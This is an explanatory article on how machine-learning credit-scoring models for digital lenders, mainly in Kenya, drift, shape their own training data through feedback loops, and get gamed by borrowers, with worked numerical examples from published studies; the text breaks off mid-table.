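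Governments can also remove information that lenders use. Shortly before the Hustler Fund began, President William Ruto announced that credit bureaus would take four to five million Kenyans off their blacklists by November 2022 (The Star, *At least 4 million Kenyans to be removed from CRB by November*, 2022). Lenders that used those listings lost a warning about past defaults. But Mwesigwa and colleagues note that about 15% of the 2.6 million people listed in 2020 owed less than $2, so the change also removed a heavy penalty for some very small debts.

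A model may still predict well after losing some of its inputs. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study at a large Rwandan phone company in which airtime top-ups alone predicted about as well as much more intrusive data. A lender can prepare by training a spare model without the inputs it's most likely to lose and comparing it with the main model on the same loans.

### When unfinished loans look like riskier borrowers

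Shoeibi and colleagues designed their audit to distinguish a change in the default rate from a change in how borrowers' characteristics relate to default. They trained three types of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 from 2016. They set their thresholds and rules of interpretation in advance to avoid tailoring their explanation to the results.

The models ranked borrowers as well in 2016 as in 2013, with AUCs of about 0.61–0.66 in both years. Models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs only 0.008–0.016 higher. But the old models underestimated the probability of default. When the researchers divided the 2016 borrowers into ten equal groups by predicted risk, the predicted and actual default rates differed by 7–8 percentage points on average. Adding the same amount to every borrower's log-odds of default cut this error to 0.5–3 points.

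The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, which increased the odds of default from 0.185 to 0.303, or by a factor of 1.64. The correction is roughly this factor, which raises a predicted risk of 10% to about 15%. The researchers needed the true 2016 default rate to choose their correction, so a lender couldn't have applied it when making those loans.

This apparent prior-probability shift may come from how the data was collected rather than from LendingClub's customers becoming riskier. The dataset leaves out loans that were still in progress at the time of collection. Defaults can end a loan early, while many repayers take the full term, so the data for recent years may overrepresent defaulters.

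Suppose LendingClub made 1,000 loans in 2016, of which 156 will default and 844 will be repaid. If all the defaults have happened by the collection date but only 514 of the other borrowers have finished paying, the dataset contains 670 loans and shows a default rate of 156 / 670, or 23.3%. In this invented case, the whole increase since 2013 comes from leaving out the 330 loans still being repaid. Shoeibi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase in the actual data arose this way, because the data don't include loan lengths or the collection date.

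The definition of default stayed the same throughout, but leaving out unfinished loans has much the same effect as changing it. Changing the deadline after which an unpaid loan counts as a default can also mislead a lender. If 200 of 1,000 borrowers haven't paid 15 days after the due date and 120 still haven't after 90 days, moving the deadline from 90 days to 15 raises the default rate from 12% to 20%, even though the borrowers haven't changed. Before concluding that its customers have changed, a lender should recalculate both years' default rates with the same deadline and track every loan for the same length of time.

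The audit could also have missed a real concept shift. When the researchers deliberately altered 2016 outcomes, their method responded clearly only after they had changed 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for one of the three types of model.

### Monitoring a model in use

A lender can combine these checks into a routine:

1. Every week, compare the applicants' features and scores with those in the training data, and look for inputs that have gone missing.
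2. Group loans by the month in which the lender made them, and compare the share unpaid at the same age, such as seven days after the due date.
3. Once the loans have had time to finish, compare predicted with actual default rates, separately for new and returning borrowers, regions and types of phone.
4. Find the cause of any change before deciding whether to adjust the probabilities, retrain the model or stop lending to a group.

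For the first step, many lenders use the population stability index (PSI). They divide a feature into bands and compare each band's share of current applicants, a, with its share of the training data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

In this invented example, the feature is the money an applicant received last month.

| Money received | Training share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
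| Under 10,000 shillings | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln(1.6) = 0.070 |
| 10,000–50,000 | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(0.9) = 0.005 |
| Over 50,000 | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × ln(0.6) = 0.051 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.127 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the applicant mix is stable, 0.1–0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher calls for action. The result here is in the middle range. If the three bands have default rates of 30%, 15% and 5%, the new mix raises the expected default rate from 16.3% to 19.5%. But the PSI measures only how much the mix has changed, so a similar shift towards richer applicants could give the same value. It would also stay at zero if the default rate doubled in every band while the mix stayed the same.

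That is why the second step matters, although small lenders will struggle with it. If a lender makes 400 loans a month and the true arrears rate is 20%, chance alone often moves the monthly figure by two percentage points. The third step can catch errors that cancel out across groups. If a model predicts 15% default for 1,000 new borrowers and 1,000 returning ones, and the true rates are 22% for new borrowers and 8% for returning ones, its overall prediction is exactly right, but it underestimates default in the first group and overestimates it in the second.

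False alarms are another problem. One of the banks that Mwesigwa and colleagues studied had at least 25 models. If each model has 15 features, each feature is checked monthly, and 1% of checks give a false alarm, staff will investigate about four false alarms a month. Moonshot retrains its models less often than the bank does because one of its data scientists puts more faith in sound assumptions about borrowers' psychology.

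The length of the loans limits how much frequent retraining can help. A lender that makes seven-day loans has new results every month, but one that makes one-year loans must rely mostly on loans made at least a year ago. If it adds only the recent loans that have already ended, it may repeat the distortion in the LendingClub data. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest that lenders first consider adjusting the probabilities if the model still ranks borrowers well, and consider retraining if a model built on new data would do much better. They haven't tested whether lenders who follow this advice make better decisions.

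## Tracking how lending decisions change later data

Lenders retrain models on the assumption that recent loans are a good guide to future ones, but their decisions help determine what the loan data show. A refusal leaves no repayment record, a high fee can push a borrower into default, and a repaid loan improves the borrower's record. Training the next model on these results creates a feedback loop.

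In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops they found into five types.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | The lender sees repayment only from people it approved |
| Feature | The borrower's record | Repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it |
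| Outcome | The chance of repayment | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| Sampling | Who applies next time | Refused applicants stop applying |
| Individual | The borrower's real circumstances | A trader buys more stock and earns more |

The model loop is the selective labels problem, in which a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves and trains its next model on those outcomes. The feature and individual loops are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite effects. A borrower who goes without stock to make a payment improves their credit record (the feature loop) but weakens their business (the individual loop). Feedback can also correct a model's errors. If a lender wrongly approves a risky group, for example, a model retrained on the resulting defaults will predict higher risk for that group.

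### One borrower on the credit limit ladder

In this invented example, the vegetable seller in Nairobi starts with a loan of 500 shillings and a 10% fee. The lender raises the limit by half after each repayment, so the next five loans are 750, 1,125, 1,688, 2,531 and 3,797 shillings. Each repayment goes into the training data as a success and raises the seller's behavioural score.

Five repaid loans are evidence that the seller is reliable, but all five were smaller than the sixth. If the seller clears 300 shillings a day, the first loan takes two days' earnings to repay and the sixth takes two weeks'. By then the lender has earned 659 shillings in fees, and a default on the sixth loan would cost it 3,797. A lender that keeps raising the limit until someone fails to pay will push many good borrowers past what they can afford, which a cap based on income would prevent.

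The ladder also gives people a reason to repay, since the seller may pay back 550 shillings partly to get the next 750. This incentive helps when a borrower has no collateral, and the lender risks only a small sum to learn whether a new borrower will repay. But if the lender later freezes its limits, a model trained while they were rising may underestimate defaults.

Lending ladders, which offer large loans only to people who have repaid small ones, can make large loans look safer than they are. According to TechCabal's *The Next Wave* (2026), Kenyan central bank data from about two years earlier showed non-performing loan ratios above 80% for loans under 1,000 shillings, while larger loans tended to do better. On a ladder, larger loans would do better even if size had no effect on repayment, because people who failed to repay small loans never get large ones.

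The 80% figure could also occur when most borrowers repay, because a non-performing ratio is the share of loans still on the lender's books that are seriously overdue. Short loans that are repaid soon leave the books, while unpaid ones stay until the lender writes them off. Suppose a lender makes 100 equal one-month loans every month, never recovers 20 of each month's loans, and writes none off. After two years it has 460 bad loans and 100 current ones, so its ratio is 82%, although four in five borrowers repaid.

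### A tiny debt at the credit bureau

Another imaginary seller borrowed 200 shillings (about $2) in 2019, lost the phone and never repaid, so the lender reported the debt to a credit reference bureau. The seller later applies to a bank that weights the bureau's score at 85% and its own at 15%. If the listing cut the bureau score from 0.85 to 0.40 and the bank's own score is 0.80, the combined score falls from 0.84 to 0.46. The bank refuses the loan, and other lenders that check the bureau may do the same. If they do, the seller has no way to build a better record, and no lender learns whether the seller would have repaid.

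The problem is worse if a model records only whether someone has a listing. Suppose 15% of listed people owe trivial sums and would default on a new loan 10% of the time, while the rest would default 40% of the time. The combined default rate is 35.5%, so a lender that accepts a rate of up to 20% would refuse them all. Including the size of the debt in the model would let the lender approve the safer group.

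The 15% in this example is Mwesigwa and colleagues' figure for the 2.6 million Kenyans listed in 2020, which would mean about 390,000 of them owed less than $2. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* cites a report that 3.2 million Kenyans had negative listings by 2020, with most of the defaults linked to mobile loans. The two totals may refer to different months, or the larger one may include people whose listings had since ended. If the larger total is correct and includes the same 390,000 people, the share owing less than $2 could be from 12% to 31%, depending on how many of the other 600,000 also owed less than that.

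Both totals are large for a country where, according to *Digital credit providers regulatory frameworks and structural power*, just over six million people have taken a digital loan in the past decade. But some listings were for other kinds of debt, so the totals don't show that half of digital borrowers were listed.

In April 2020 the Central Bank of Kenya stopped lenders from listing debts under 1,000 shillings, but lenders can still pursue small debts in other ways. Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts* (2024) describes insulting messages sent to a borrower over a debt of 432 shillings, about $3.35. Lenders need some penalty for default, but shutting someone out of credit over $2 can cost that person far more than the lender lost.

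### How refusals change who applies

Refusals can also make the next group of applicants riskier. Pagan and colleagues give a similar example from voice assistants, which recognize non-native speakers' speech less accurately. If those speakers stop using the product, the company collects fewer recordings of them, and the next version may be even less accurate for them.

A lender's refusals can distort its later data if the applicants who would have repaid are less likely to apply again. In an invented example, 1,000 people with basic phones apply for loans, and 80% of them would repay. The lender refuses 700, of whom 560 would have repaid and 140 would not. Half of the 560 give up or find another lender, but 90% of the 140 apply again because they have fewer alternatives. The returning group contains 280 people who would repay and 126 who would not, so its repayment rate would be 69%, compared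 with 80% for everyone who was refused. If the lender approves some of the returning applicants and retrains its model, the new data will seem to justify the original refusals. It is unclear how strong this effect is among real digital borrowers.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that change the data used to judge them. Its opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

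They write θ for the model's parameters, such as the weights in a logistic regression, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D stays the same whichever model the lender chooses. If it doesn't, there are two different ways for a model to be "best":

- A stable model is the best model for the data that it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model again.
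- An optimal model has the lowest error on its own data, compared with the error every other model would have on the data that model would produce.

With ℓ for the loss, a measure of prediction error on an observation z, the definitions are:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

For a simple example, take a lender that predicts one default rate for a whole group and charges higher fees when the prediction is higher. If it predicted no defaults, 10% of borrowers would still default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises fees enough to add half a point to the actual rate:

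actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The lender starts by predicting 10% and retrains on each round's outcomes. The last column shows what would happen if each predicted point added 1.2 points instead.

| Round | Actual default rate, response of 0.5 | Actual default rate, response of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 19.4% | 74.4% |

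With the weaker response, the predicted default rate settles at 20%, because 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. The model is then stable and accurate, but half of the defaults it predicts come from the fees it leads the lender to charge. With the stronger response, the default rate keeps rising until the lender stops lending to the group.

The optimal model in the weaker case predicts no defaults. Although 10% of borrowers do default, its average squared error is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable model. The error is lower because predicting no defaults leads to low fees, which prevent some defaults. The model is optimal only in prediction error, and a lender that set its fees as if nobody defaulted would probably lose money.

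Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and

ε < γ / β

ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ, the strength of convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. β, the smoothness constant, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, γ equals β, so retraining is guaranteed to converge if ε is below 1, and an ε of 0.5 at least halves the distance each time.

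For a lender, this means borrowers must react weakly enough that each retraining needs a smaller correction than the last. Gradual changes in fees may meet this condition, but a sharp cut-off can break it. Suppose a lender gives each member of a group 5,000 shillings if the group's predicted default rate is below 20%, and 500 otherwise. If 30% of the group default on the large loans and 10% on the small ones, the lender will switch between the two amounts at every retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which no stable model exists.

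The theorem has other limits. A lender usually doesn't know ε, and a stable model may still be bad for borrowers. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that the basic theory has no memory, since it treats people as reacting to each model as if it were the first. This assumption fits credit poorly because a borrower's record carries the effects of past decisions, though some later work adds memory to the theory.

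Other researchers have relaxed the mathematical conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without a convex loss, under different assumptions about how the data shift. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that holds no matter how strongly people react to the model. The lender updates its model with a "no-regret" method, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and then picks at random from all the models it has used. This random choice is approximately stable, but a lender might struggle to explain to an applicant why a randomly chosen model refused them.

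A more practical step is to make the predicted risk depend on the interest rate, as Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest. A lender could do the same with the loan size, and then compare the risk of lending 500 shillings at 10% with that of lending 5,000 at 20%. The lender would need data on past loans whose terms varied for reasons unrelated to risk. If only risky borrowers paid high rates, the model couldn't separate the effect of the rate from the risk that led to it.

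### When a profitable loan lowers the borrower's score

A loan can also be good for the lender and bad for the borrower's credit record. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what a single round of lending does to credit scores. In their example, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. For a borrower with repayment probability p, the expected change is

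75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds. That threshold depends on an assumed gain of 75 points for repayment and loss of 150 for default, so a different scoring system would give a different one.

Liu and colleagues also assume that any loan profitable enough for the bank to make will raise the borrower's expected score. Under that assumption, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption is reasonable for a bank that earns modest interest and loses the whole principal in a default, because its loans are profitable only when repayment is very likely.

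Expensive loans, however, can make money for the lender while lowering the borrower's expected score. This can happen when the fee f is more than half the principal L, which puts the break-even repayment probability, L / (L + f), below two-thirds. With a 60% fee and a 65% chance of repayment, the lender expects to gain 40 shillings on a loan of 1,000, while the borrower's expected score falls by about four points.

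Few single loans cost that much, and even the borrowers in Malawi who repaid latest paid a fee of only 32.5%. But at that fee, a lender that recovers 40% of defaulted principal breaks even with a repayment rate of 64.9%, which is below two-thirds.

The credit limit ladder can have the same effect at a much lower fee. On a first loan of 500 shillings with a 10% fee and a 60% chance of repayment, the lender expects to lose 170 shillings. Lending is still worthwhile if each customer who repays brings in more than 283 shillings of later profit. The first loan lowers the borrower's expected score by 15 points, although those who repay may gain more from later loans.

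Lending too little can also hurt borrowers. The table describes an invented group of 100 applicants. Its last column shows the fee above which lending to each type of borrower becomes profitable, assuming the fee doesn't affect repayment.

| Applicants | Chance of repayment | Expected score change per person | Total change | Profitable above a fee of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +1,050 | 11% |
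| 30 | 70% | +7.5 | +225 | 43% |
| 50 | 50% | −37.5 | −1,875 | 100% |

A lender that charges 20% approves only the safest 20 people and raises the group's scores by 1,050 points in total. If it charges 50%, it also approves the next 30 people, and the total gain rises to 1,275 points. Approving everyone would lower the group's scores by 600 points in total.

Liu and colleagues show that requiring equal approval rates between groups, either for all applicants or only for those who would repay, can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Such rules are more likely to help when the lender has been underestimating the group's creditworthiness. They suggest that a lender could instead choose the approvals that most improve the group's scores while limiting lost profit. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, which few lenders have.

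### What the 2026 simulations add

In 2026, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo published three papers on these loops. In the one on long-term fairness with selective labels, they warn that an algorithm can reduce the measured gap between groups without reducing the true gap, by exploiting errors in the predicted outcomes of refused applicants. They propose limiting both the measured gap and the error that those predictions can introduce. For two of their three fairness measures, a lender would need to keep each below five percentage points to keep the true gap below 10. They tested the method in partly synthetic environments.

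*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on approved applicants can lead a lender far from the stable model, even if its decisions have no effect on borrowers. In the paper's example, everyone would repay, but the model cannot score one type of applicant, who make up 90% of the total, higher than the other type. A model trained on everyone would score both types equally and approve them all. A lender that starts by approving only the smaller type sees those applicants repay, puts even more weight on the difference between the types, and keeps refusing the other 90%.

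Their remedy keeps refused applicants in the training data and assumes a plausible range for each one's chance of repayment. The range is narrower for people who resemble past borrowers, and training guards against the worst case within it. The model stays within a bounded distance of the stable one, though it may never settle. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, it came closer to the stable model than the alternatives did. But the lender has to know how much repayment rates can differ between similar people, and it can't learn that from approved applicants alone, so approving a small random sample of applicants would help it estimate the difference.

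*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines whether fairer lending can eventually benefit the lender too. It can if people just below the cut-off repay, improve their scores and become better customers. In a simulation with 500,000 applicants, the lender gained one unit from a repaid loan and lost five from a default. Scores rose 75 points after repayment and fell 150 after default, as in Liu and colleagues' example. In this simulation, lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580, while leaving it unchanged for white applicants, reduced rejections without raising the lender's later losses.

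That result came from a rule that protects the worst-off group without reducing approvals for the other. A rule that equalised the groups partly by refusing more white applicants did best for the lender when it gave fairness no weight. The simulation also deducts 50 points from everyone who is refused, so anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying has a higher expected score if approved. Liu and colleagues assume that refusal leaves a score unchanged, which puts the threshold at 67%. They acknowledge that a refused application can lower a real score, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default.

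The delayed-cost paper also shows that a lender's predictions can improve because its borrowers become worse off. In an extreme version of the simulation, scores could only fall. As the lender approved more risky Black applicants, many defaulted and their scores dropped. The lender could then correctly refuse them the next time they applied, so its accuracy improved while their average chance of repaying fell. A lender that monitored only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the harm to borrowers.

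The simulations of selective labels and delayed harm both start from US FICO data and use rules that researchers chose for how scores respond to loans. The results show what can happen under those rules, but they don't measure what happens to thin-file borrowers in Nairobi.

### Are digital lenders turning to salaried borrowers?

If thin-file lending keeps producing losses, lenders may move to customers whose incomes they can see. TechCabal argues that this is happening in Africa. Tala's restructuring in June 2026 affected seven of its roughly 85 Kenyan employees, and an earlier round in April 2025 affected 28. The company is moving towards partnerships and embedded finance (loans offered inside another company's service). Branch also cut staff in Kenya and Nigeria in 2026, despite a global profit of about $30 million.

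These changes involve more than a move to salaried workers. TechCabal's examples of people with visible income include shopkeepers with sales records as well as employees with payslips. 4G Capital, which uses field staff and lends mainly to merchants and small businesses, has lent more than $1 billion in Kenya and Uganda. In November 2026, allAfrica reported that Tala would lend in Latin America through two cryptocurrency wallets, whose customers may have limited access to banks.

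The evidence on salaried borrowers comes mostly from firms other than Tala and Branch. GPA's *Fintechs replace payday loans with earned wage access solutions* (2026) reports that the Kenyan firms Switchlink Africa and Little are promoting services that let employees draw earned wages before payday. Wamuswa's *More workers turn to affordable digital salary advances* reports growing demand for such advances. These reports suggest that salary-linked credit is expanding, but not that Tala or Branch has replaced its poorer customers with employees.

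TechCabal blames the old business's weakness on low and unpredictable incomes, and argues that better models can't give people money to repay. That is plausible, but its main evidence is the non-performing ratio for small loans, which can be very high even when most borrowers repay. Lending to a random sample of applicants would be a better test. If the applicants a model ranks safest often default, and few of the applicants it would refuse repay, incomes are probably the main problem. If many of the applicants it would refuse repay, the model is missing good borrowers.

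Higher interest costs for lenders are a weaker explanation. Borrowing 1,000 shillings for 30 days costs a lender about 8 shillings at 10% a year and 16 at 20%. With a 10% fee on the loan, the extra 8 shillings raises the break-even repayment rate only from 91.7% to 92.4%. Investors' willingness to wait for profits may matter more, because a lender using a credit limit ladder may need money to cover losses on first loans before repeat customers become profitable. TechCabal reports that investors used to reward growth and now want better margins, but it gives no figures for Tala's or Branch's funding costs.

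Regulation may add to the pressure. An earlier issue of TechCabal's *The Next Wave* (2026) describes a draft Kenyan framework, released in March 2026, that would require lenders to assess and document a borrower's ability to repay. Lenders could do this more easily for someone with a payslip than for a vegetable seller paid in cash. But Tala made its 2025 cuts almost a year before the draft appeared, so the draft is unlikely to have started the shift.

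## Allowing for borrowers who learn what the score rewards

Borrowers also change a lender's data on purpose. If the vegetable seller in Nairobi notices that a busy M-Pesa account brings a higher credit limit, the seller can make the account busier without selling more vegetables. The lender trained its model mostly on people who had no reason to do this, so its scores may be wrong for those who do.

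### What borrowers do to get larger loans

A data scientist at a large Nairobi bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers had learned to raise their limits by using their accounts often and keeping plenty of money in them, which made account activity "subject to manipulation". The bank responded by adding other features to the score and capping how far activity alone could raise a limit.

The bank weights the credit bureau's score at 85% and its own at 15%, which has a similar effect. Suppose a customer has a bureau score of 0.70 and an internal score of 0.40, and the cut-off is 0.75. The combined score is 0.655. Even if extra transfers pushed the internal score to the maximum of 1.0, the combined score would reach only 0.745, and the bank would still refuse. But the weighting limits honest customers just as much. A borrower with a thin bureau file whose sales have really grown gains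 no more than someone who passed the same money back and forth, and most of the borrower's combined score still depends on that thin file.

Some borrowers change SIM cards when they owe money, which can give them a clean start with a lender that identifies people by phone number. Others repay small loans to raise their credit limit, intending to default on a larger one. On the credit limit ladder described earlier, where the limit grows by half after each repayment, someone who repays five loans and keeps the sixth comes out 3,138 shillings ahead after fees. Until they default, their record looks the same as an honest borrower's. If the limit grew by only 10% each time, matching the 10% fee, they would gain 500 shillings, the same as if they had kept the first loan. Slower growth removes the extra gain from defaulting later, but it also makes honest borrowers wait longer for a useful sum.

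Organised fraud can cost much more. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. It also cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger digital loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in a mobile-money account. Customers think about what lenders reward, but neither source shows how often this leads to bad loans.

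### Faking, improving and getting by

Borrowers who save more to raise their limit are hardly cheating, since the savings are real. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) gives a loan applicant three options: report the truth at no cost, fake a better record at a low cost, or make a real improvement at a high cost. A seller could fake a sale by sending 2,000 shillings to a cousin and getting it back, or improve the business by opening a second stall.

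A seller who responds to the score by asking customers to pay by M-Pesa instead of cash changes their digital footprint a great deal without changing the business, but the lender then sees sales that it used to miss. If the lender treats every response to the score as cheating, it will throw away useful information.

A common American practice is much closer to pure faking. Credit scores there count accounts on which a person is an "authorised user", someone who may spend on a card without being liable for the bill. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes "credit repair" companies that charge people to be added to a stranger's old, well-kept account. The customer never receives a card and repays debts no better than before. The paper cites an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit category.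 Score developers can't easily drop the feature, because US rules require lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and credit records don't show which authorised users are spouses.

People also do things to get by that look like manipulation. Relatives may lend each other money when it is short and repay it later, which produces the same messages as a faked sale. Someone may change a SIM card because their phone was stolen. Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that lenders who search for gaming end up treating ordinary behaviour as suspicious. Moonshot's check for shared phones might do the same. Lenders could learn whether people with such a pattern repay by approving a few of them at random.

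### When a measure becomes a target

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. The law is usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This is a little too strong for credit scoring, where a measure can stay useful if the effort or expense of changing it outweighs what people would gain, or if good borrowers find it easier to change than bad ones.

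Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned the problem into a game between a "Jury", here the lender, and a "Contestant", here the applicant:

1. The lender publishes a rule f that accepts or refuses applicants according to their features x. It knows the cost c(x, x′) of changing features from x to x′.
2. The applicant sees the rule and changes x to whatever x′ gives the best result after subtracting the cost.
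3. The lender applies the rule to x′, but wants its decisions to match the applicant's true quality, h(x).

The lender's best achievable accuracy, given that applicants will respond in this way, is called the strategic maximum.

Suppose a lender wants sellers whose true monthly turnover is at least 50,000 shillings. Approval is worth 200 shillings to an applicant, and each 1,000 shillings of fake turnover costs 20 in transfer fees, so applicants will fake up to 10,000 shillings of turnover. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 50,000, everyone with a true turnover of at least 40,000 qualifies. If it publishes 60,000, only sellers with a true turnover of at least 50,000 qualify. The decisions are correct again, but a seller with a true turnover of 52,000 now has to pay 160 shillings in fees to fake the other 8,000.

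Hardt and colleagues proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also found an efficient method for some types of cost, including those in the model that Björkegren and colleagues used in Kenya, which has a linear score and quadratic costs.

### How far behaviour moves

The manipulation cost is what a person gives up, such as money, time or convenience, to change a behaviour that the score uses. Björkegren and colleagues assume that this cost rises with the square of the change, so a few extra texts are easy to send but each further one is harder.

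Take one behaviour with weight β in the score and cost c. Changing it by an amount m gives the person a benefit of βm and costs ½cm². One more small step brings β and costs cm, so the person stops when the two are equal:

cm = β, and therefore m = β / c

With several behaviours, the weights form a list β and the costs form a matrix C, whose off-diagonal entries allow one behaviour to make another easier or harder to change. The result has the same form:

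observed behaviour = x + C⁻¹β

where x is what the person would do if nobody were scoring it.

In an invented example, a lender sets a borrower's limit at 200 shillings, plus 12 for each transfer received in a week and 12 for each different supplier paid. For simplicity, borrowers value an extra shilling of limit at one shilling. Borrowers can easily add transfers with a friend's help, but paying a new supplier usually means buying something.

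| Behaviour | Weight | Cost c | Change in behaviour | Rise in limit | Cost to the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers received | 12 | 1 | +12 | 144 | 72 |
| Different suppliers paid | 12 | 12 | +1 | 12 | 6 |

The weights are equal, but borrowers change the easier behaviour 12 times as much as the harder one. If these changes take the same effort for all borrowers, every limit rises by 156 shillings. The lender can return every limit to its original value by cutting the fixed part of the formula, the intercept, from 200 to 44. The ranking never changes. Each borrower who adapts still spends effort worth 78 shillings, and anyone who doesn't adapt ends up with a limit 156 shillings lower.

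An intercept can't correct the score when costs differ between people. The next table looks only at transfers, still with a weight of 12.

| Borrower | Natural transfers | Cost c | Change | Observed transfers | After subtracting the average change of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | +3 | 33 | 26 |
| B | 24 | 1 | +12 | 36 | 29 |
| C | 20 | 2 | +6 | 26 | 19 |

Borrower A has the most genuine business but now ranks below Borrower B, who finds transfers easier to fake. The lender can't tell from 36 transfers whether someone is a busy trader or is skilled at faking them.

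Björkegren and colleagues' robust method chooses weights by how well they will predict after people respond. Ordinary regression picks the α and β that minimise the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is the outcome the lender wants to predict. The robust version minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))²

Each weight now affects the score twice, directly and through the behaviour it encourages. Manipulation adds β²/c to a person's score, so halving a weight from 12 to 6 cuts B's gain from 144 points to 36, while a genuine transfer loses only half its value. The method therefore usually shrinks the weight on a behaviour that is easy to change instead of dropping it. It can even increase the weight if the people who find the behaviour easy to change are also the borrowers the lender wants, because manipulation then helps identify them.

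### Paying people in Nairobi to change their phone use

Björkegren and colleagues measured these costs in an experiment with 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi. With the Busara Center, a research organisation, they built Smart Sensing, an app that imitated a lending app. It recorded when people called and texted, which apps they used, where they went and their battery levels, and turned these records into more than 1,000 features.

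Financial regulations prevented the team from lending, so it paid participants rewards instead. Each Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday, and the team paid by mobile money the next day. In the final stage, payments averaged about $3 to $4 a week, somewhat below the $4.80 the researchers give for a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time.

In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could see their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) drew each rate at random from six multiples of a base amount, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Two of the six were negative, so some people started with a larger payment and lost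 money for each call or text. If heavy texters could have chosen the texting reward, the researchers couldn't have separated its effect from those participants' usual habits.

The table shows some of the measured costs. One Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent. The last column gives β / c for a reward of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Cost (cents per action²) | Predicted extra actions a week |
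|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person called during working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |

Texts were far easier to change than calls, presumably because they cost less to send. Complex patterns, such as the average length of a call or how much texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than either. The estimated costs of changing them run into the millions, but the exact ratios mean little because a second added to an average call isn't comparable with one extra text. Rewarding one behavior could also change another. When the app paid people for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

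The individual estimates are rough. In a simpler analysis, each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts, with a standard error of 16. The broad difference between texts and calls is more reliable than any single figure. Calls in Nairobi were estimated to be about 14 times as hard to manipulate as texts, which casts doubt on the common shortcut in computer science of treating every feature as equally easy to manipulate. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), for instance, uses this shortcut when testing its method on a set of loan records.

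People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with those at the 90th percentile of ability finding it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. Technical skill explained only a little of this difference, as people who described their skills as advanced found manipulation about 9% easier. A lender would therefore struggle to predict who will manipulate its score most.

### What it cost to reveal the rule

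In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people who used their phones like a particular type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned either a robust rule or a standard one built with LASSO, a technique that keeps only a few useful features. They also randomly chose some participants to see the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders, while the others learned only what the app was predicting.

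The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each call made, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.542 cents each, but reduced the penalty for each text sent to 0.107 cents. It also replaced the payment for texts received with a small penalty for evening texts.

The next table shows the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics, across all outcomes tested.

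| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
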